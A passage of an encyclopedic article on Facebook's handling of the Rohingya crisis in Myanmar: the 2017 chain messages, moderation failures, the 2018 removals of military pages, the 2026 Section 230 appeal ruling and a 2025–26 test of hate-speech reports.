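The New York Times, citing two unnamed people, attributed the campaign to the intelligence arm of Myanmar's military. They said it spread the warnings through widely followed accounts posing as news sites and celebrity fan pages, and used the anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks to make the warnings more convincing. The military did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

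The celebrity pages that the military secretly ran fit this explanation, but a Facebook page could not normally start a Messenger conversation with someone who had never written to it. Whoever sent the messages in bulk would probably have needed ordinary user accounts as well.

The military also had a possible motive, since fear of attacks across the country would make the clearance operations look more necessary. Kyaw Ye Lynn reported at the time that many people suspected official warnings of serving that purpose. But Buddhist nationalists could also have wanted a confrontation and sent the messages, or an ordinary rumour could have grown out of the military's announcement of 5 September. Such a rumour would more naturally have produced the message to Buddhists than a matching one to Muslims with the same date.

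Other accounts do little to confirm the attribution. Fink's article, published a month before the newspaper's report, does not name a sender. Rio wrote in 2020 that civil society "believes" the military was responsible, but she cites the newspaper elsewhere in her account of the military's online operations, so her statement may not be independent of it. *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* says there is evidence that people often planted rumours of attacks. It gives the September messages as an example but does not say who wrote them.

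The evidence for an organised campaign is therefore stronger than the evidence that military intelligence was behind it. The paired texts and the many unknown senders are hard to explain as a spontaneous panic, but the claim about military intelligence still depends on two anonymous sources. Facebook could have checked that claim against its records, which could have shown which accounts sent the earliest copies and whether the people behind those accounts also ran the military's hidden pages.

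## What Facebook did at the time

### Who detected the chain messages?

In April 2018 Ezra Klein of the news site Vox asked Mark Zuckerberg whether Facebook was too big to manage its service in countries like Myanmar. Zuckerberg replied that Facebook had caught the September chain messages itself. He said that "our systems detect that that's going on" and that the company stopped the messages from going through (Klein 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg on Facebook’s hardest year, and what comes next*).

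Three days after the interview appeared, the six Myanmar civil society organisations that had reported the messages replied in an open letter (2018): "We believe your system, in this case, was us."

The evidence favours the groups' account. Facebook told Bloomberg that week what its software looked for on Messenger. *Facebook Scans the Photos, Links and Some of the Conversations You Send* (Davies, 2018) gives the company's examples, which were known images of child abuse and links to malware. Such software matches pictures and web addresses against a list of known ones, so it would have missed a newly written rumour in Burmese. Facebook might still have noticed that a few accounts were messaging large numbers of strangers, but it has published nothing to show that it did. BuzzFeed pointed out that by "systems" Zuckerberg could also have meant people.

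Accounts of the delay differ. According to BusinessLIVE's *Myanmar activists get Mark Zuckerberg’s attention in fight against Facebook hate speech* (2018), Facebook took three days to act after the groups reported the messages. The groups said those three days came before their email of 9 September, and that the warning reached Zuckerberg a little over four days after the messages began. If so, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the messages, and the main failure was in detecting them.

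The groups complained that Facebook relied too much on outsiders, who had succeeded only because one of them knew senior staff personally. They also said it had no proper way to escalate dangerous content to staff who could act on it at once. Users could not mark a report as urgent, and the groups knew of no Burmese-speaking employee they could contact directly. The person who raised the alarm had to be confident in English and well connected.

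Their third complaint was that Facebook's policy staff met them regularly, but the engineers and data specialists who could make lasting fixes to the product did not. The groups wanted Facebook to trace flagged messages to their source, identify repeat offenders and find duplicates of posts it had already judged hateful. Their last complaint was that, seven months after the incident, Facebook had not told them what had happened or what it had changed.

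Zuckerberg answered the next day from his personal email address. Roose and Mozur (2018), in *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here’s His Apology*, report that he apologised for not being "sufficiently clear" about the groups' role. He said he had meant to draw attention to the artificial intelligence Facebook was building to find abusive content before users reported it. He also promised an easier way to report Messenger conversations, and said the company had added "dozens more" Burmese-speaking reviewers and a product team for Myanmar. He did not say whether any software had detected the September messages.

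The groups replied that he had listed Facebook's efforts, but they cared about results. They asked how many reports the company received from Myanmar, how many led to a removal and how long each took. They also asked how many full-time reviewers spoke Burmese, and asked again about duplicates, which they had raised in a December 2017 briefing. Rio, who had sent the original warning, told The New York Times that much of Facebook's work was "cosmetic".

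### Changes to Messenger

Facebook has not explained how it stopped the chain messages. It could read most Messenger conversations on its own servers in 2017, so once the groups had supplied the text, staff could have searched for other copies and blocked them. It is not known whether they also traced the first senders.

The groups said that Messenger, at least in Myanmar, had no function for reporting a message. Facebook told Bloomberg that people could report messages, and Zuckerberg wrote about making the existing mechanism "easier to find". A way to report messages may therefore have existed, but it was of little use if organisations that monitored Facebook as part of their work could not find it. By July 2018 the company had introduced new reporting tools for Messenger, according to WIRED.

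Facebook did not limit forwarding on Messenger until September 2020, when it announced that users could forward a message to no more than five people or groups at a time. The limit slows a rumour because a sender has to forward it again for every five recipients. It does little to stop copying and pasting, the usual method in Myanmar.

In 2017 Messenger users had to turn on end-to-end encryption themselves, and Facebook could search its servers for copies of a rumour in unencrypted messages. In December 2023 the company, by then renamed Meta, began making this encryption the default for personal conversations, so that only the people in a conversation can read its messages. Meta cannot search its servers for duplicates of an encrypted message, because two encrypted copies of the same sentence look different.

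Meta can still act on reports, because a recipient who reports an encrypted message sends the company a readable copy. It can also see that an account is contacting hundreds of strangers, even if it cannot read the messages. Meta therefore has some ways to stop a bulk sender, but it can do very little about a warning that friends and relatives pass on in good faith. Encryption also keeps the company from reading the messages of people who are documenting abuses.

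### Rohingya posts and the ban on ARSA

In September 2017 Facebook also removed posts by Rohingya who were trying to publicise the killings. Mohammad Anwar, an activist in Kuala Lumpur, told the Daily Beast that the company had repeatedly deleted his posts about the army's actions in Rakhine. *Facebook Under Fire for Removing Reports of Ethnic Cleansing* (Roberts, 2017) says that other users had photographs and, in one case, a poem removed.

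Facebook admitted "errors". It said its policy was to remove graphic content from Myanmar only when people shared it to celebrate the violence, not to condemn it. Roberts thought some removals might have followed demands from Myanmar's government or its supporters. An unnamed person close to Facebook denied that the government had pressured the company, and told him that moderators had struggled to judge quickly why someone had posted a picture. The person also said the company was restoring posts and getting help from Burmese speakers.

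That explanation fits photographs of corpses but not a poem. Organised complaints by hostile users could explain both. An Amnesty International researcher told the Daily Beast that there appeared to be a campaign to report Rohingya accounts and get them closed. Such a campaign can work without a government order, as long as there are enough complaints to bring a post before a reviewer who knows little about Myanmar.

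On 20 September the Guardian reported that Facebook had classed ARSA as a dangerous organisation. Moderators were to delete anything the group posted and anything that praised it. Facebook said it had acted because of ARSA's violence and not at the government's request.

A ban on ARSA was defensible on those grounds. But Facebook left up the pages of the Tatmadaw, which was killing far more people. Min Aung Hlaing kept his page for almost another year. As a result, the army could publish its version of events on Facebook and ARSA could not. The ban also made Facebook more likely to wrongly delete posts by ordinary Rohingya, because a moderator could confuse sympathy for the victims with praise for ARSA. Nobody has shown how many of the deletions happened this way.

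### Too few reviewers, and software that could not read Burmese

Facebook had known for years about hate speech and fake pages on its platform in Myanmar. Aela Callan, a foreign correspondent on a fellowship at Stanford University, raised both with one of its vice-presidents in November 2013 and returned to its headquarters with a Myanmar colleague in March 2014. According to WIRED, she learned that a single Burmese speaker, in Dublin, was reviewing reported content. Facebook would say only that it had employed Burmese-speaking reviewers since 2013. After anti-Muslim riots in Mandalay in July 2014, the company promised to speed up a Burmese translation of its rules, which it published 14 months later.

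Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people who reviewed problem posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. The company has not given a number for August 2017. In July 2018 it told WIRED that it had "dozens" and aimed to double that number by the end of the year. In November 2018 it reported 99.

Facebook had about 1,200 moderators in Germany, which had strict laws on hate speech. Jes Petersen, who ran the technology hub Phandeeyar, calculated that Facebook would have needed about 800 in Myanmar to match Germany's ratio of moderators to users. The comparison is rough, because moderators in Germany also handled other languages and nobody knew how many real users Myanmar had. But even a much smaller estimate would have been far above the number of moderators Facebook had for Myanmar.

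Local organisations told TIME that removing a reported post could take days or weeks (*Could Facebook Have Helped Stop the Spread of Hate in Myanmar?*). Senator Patrick Leahy raised one such case, a threat against the journalist Aung Naing Soe, when Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018. He later asked in writing why the post had stayed up so long. Facebook replied that it could not answer without more information about the pages involved, though Aung Naing Soe had spoken publicly about the post. He told WIRED that nobody from Facebook had contacted him.

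Software could not make up for the shortage of people. Most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese letters that is incompatible with Unicode, the international standard. The same sentence could therefore reach Facebook as two different sequences of codes, and a program trained on one would misread the other. Facebook's translation tool was also poor. Reuters found that it had turned a call to kill every "kalar" in Myanmar into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

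Facebook said in August 2018 that in the last quarter of 2017 it had found only 13 per cent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it. The share rose to 52 per cent by the second quarter of 2018. These percentages do not measure how much hate speech Facebook missed, because they cover only what it removed. Facebook relied on reports for most of its removals shortly after the clearance operations began, which is another reason to doubt that software detected the chain messages.

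Facebook had no office in Myanmar. In June 2018 the Ministry of Information suggested that it open one, but Facebook said it had no plans to and that teams in different time zones could cover the country around the clock. An office would have given local groups someone to call, but it would also have put employees within reach of a government whose officials were spreading false claims about the Rohingya. Facebook could have hired more Burmese speakers elsewhere without that risk.

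### The removals of August 2018

Facebook began acting against prominent nationalists early in 2018. It banned the monk Wirathu in February and later took down the pages of other monks and nationalist organisations, after pressure from civil society groups.

Facebook acted against the military on 27 August 2018, a year and two days after the ARSA attacks. It removed 18 Facebook accounts, one Instagram account and 52 pages, which it said almost 12 million people followed. It also banned 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing and the military's television network, Myawady. The Fact-Finding Mission had called that day for Min Aung Hlaing and other generals to be investigated for genocide, and Facebook cited the Mission's findings. The company admitted in its announcement that it had been "too slow to act".

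Most of the pages and accounts Facebook removed had concealed who ran them. Facebook attributed 46 of the pages and 12 of the accounts to coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and it needed an investigation to find out who ran a beauty queen's fan page. Min Aung Hlaing wrote about an unfinished "Bengali problem" on a page that had always carried his name, so the difficulty of finding hidden pages does not explain why Facebook left that page up.

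Facebook kept the data from what it removed, and in 2020 it began sharing some of it with the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). The military kept returning to the platform. In December 2018 the company took down another 425 pages in Myanmar for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, some of them linked to the military. It did not ban the military as a whole until February 2021, after the military had overthrown the elected government.

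### The Rohingya lawsuit against Meta

Two Rohingya women sued Meta in California on behalf of refugees, seeking at least $150 billion. A lower court dismissed the case, ruling that they had sued too late. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal, but relied instead on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users publish. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Nelson and Berzon (2026) explain the court's reasoning and their own misgivings about it.

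The women argued that Facebook was a defective product. Like Amnesty, they objected that it promoted hateful posts because these drew reactions. They added that likes and comments encouraged people to write more such posts, and that users could not report posts in Burmese. Section 230 applies if a claim treats an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The women said their claim was about Meta's own design. But under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, recommending a user's post is part of publishing it, so the court held that the claim was about the posts.

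Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, contrasted the case with an earlier one about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. That filter could do harm without anyone reading another user's post, whereas the harm the Rohingya women alleged depended on what people in Myanmar had written. The court also held that Meta had not helped create the posts, because its ranking treated anti-Rohingya content like any other content that drew reactions.

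The complaint about reporting in Burmese might have had a better chance, because in 2025 the Ninth Circuit had allowed a claim against Twitter over its system for reporting content. But the Rohingya plaintiffs mentioned the point only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so the court treated it as abandoned. They also argued that Myanmar's law should apply, but their expert could find no case there involving a social media company.

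All three judges thought their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Marsha Berzon, joined by William Fletcher, would not count recommendations as publishing and urged a larger panel to reconsider. Nelson agreed that the precedents had departed from the law's original meaning, though he saw a stronger case against personalised recommendations than against the ranking in this lawsuit.

The plaintiffs asked for such a rehearing and Meta opposed it, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. In November 2026, different Ninth Circuit judges applied the same precedents in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a case about sex trafficking on Instagram.

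The Rohingya ruling does not clear Facebook of contributing to the violence. At this stage of a case, judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask whether the law would allow them to win. The women never reached the stage where they could demand Meta's internal records about the News Feed in Myanmar.

### A test of Facebook's moderation in 2025–26

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tested how Facebook handles hate speech now. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the organisation found 232 public posts that it judged serious enough that international human rights law permits or requires restricting them. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Most used slurs or accused a whole group of crimes, and very few called for violence. The researchers reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the study.

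Each of the 232 posts was watched for a month without intervention, and 132 of them (57 per cent) disappeared in that time. The remaining 100 were then reported from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar, and Facebook removed three. It removed 13 more after appeals against its refusals, leaving 84 online.

The 57 per cent probably overstates Facebook's performance on these posts, because some users may have deleted their own posts. The three per cent may understate how well the reporting system works, because the researchers reported only posts that had already been up for a month. Facebook's reviewers may also have disagreed with the researchers about some posts. The sample came largely from keyword searches, so it cannot show how common hate speech is on Facebook or how the company treats it in general.

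Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers sent them, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. Successful reports and appeals showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggested that a computer may have closed old cases without anyone assessing them, but could not rule out other causes, such as Facebook processing decisions in batches.

Meta had also changed its policy before the test began. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company's software would look mainly for illegal content and the most serious violations, to make fewer mistaken removals. Facebook's worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Meta does not publish these figures by country, so the effect in Myanmar is unknown.

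In their 2018 reply to Zuckerberg, the Myanmar groups asked whether Facebook had a target for reviewing reports, because it seemed to deal with most of them shortly after 48 hours. In Human Rights Myanmar's test, Facebook had decided about a third of the reports by then, and the median decision took four days.
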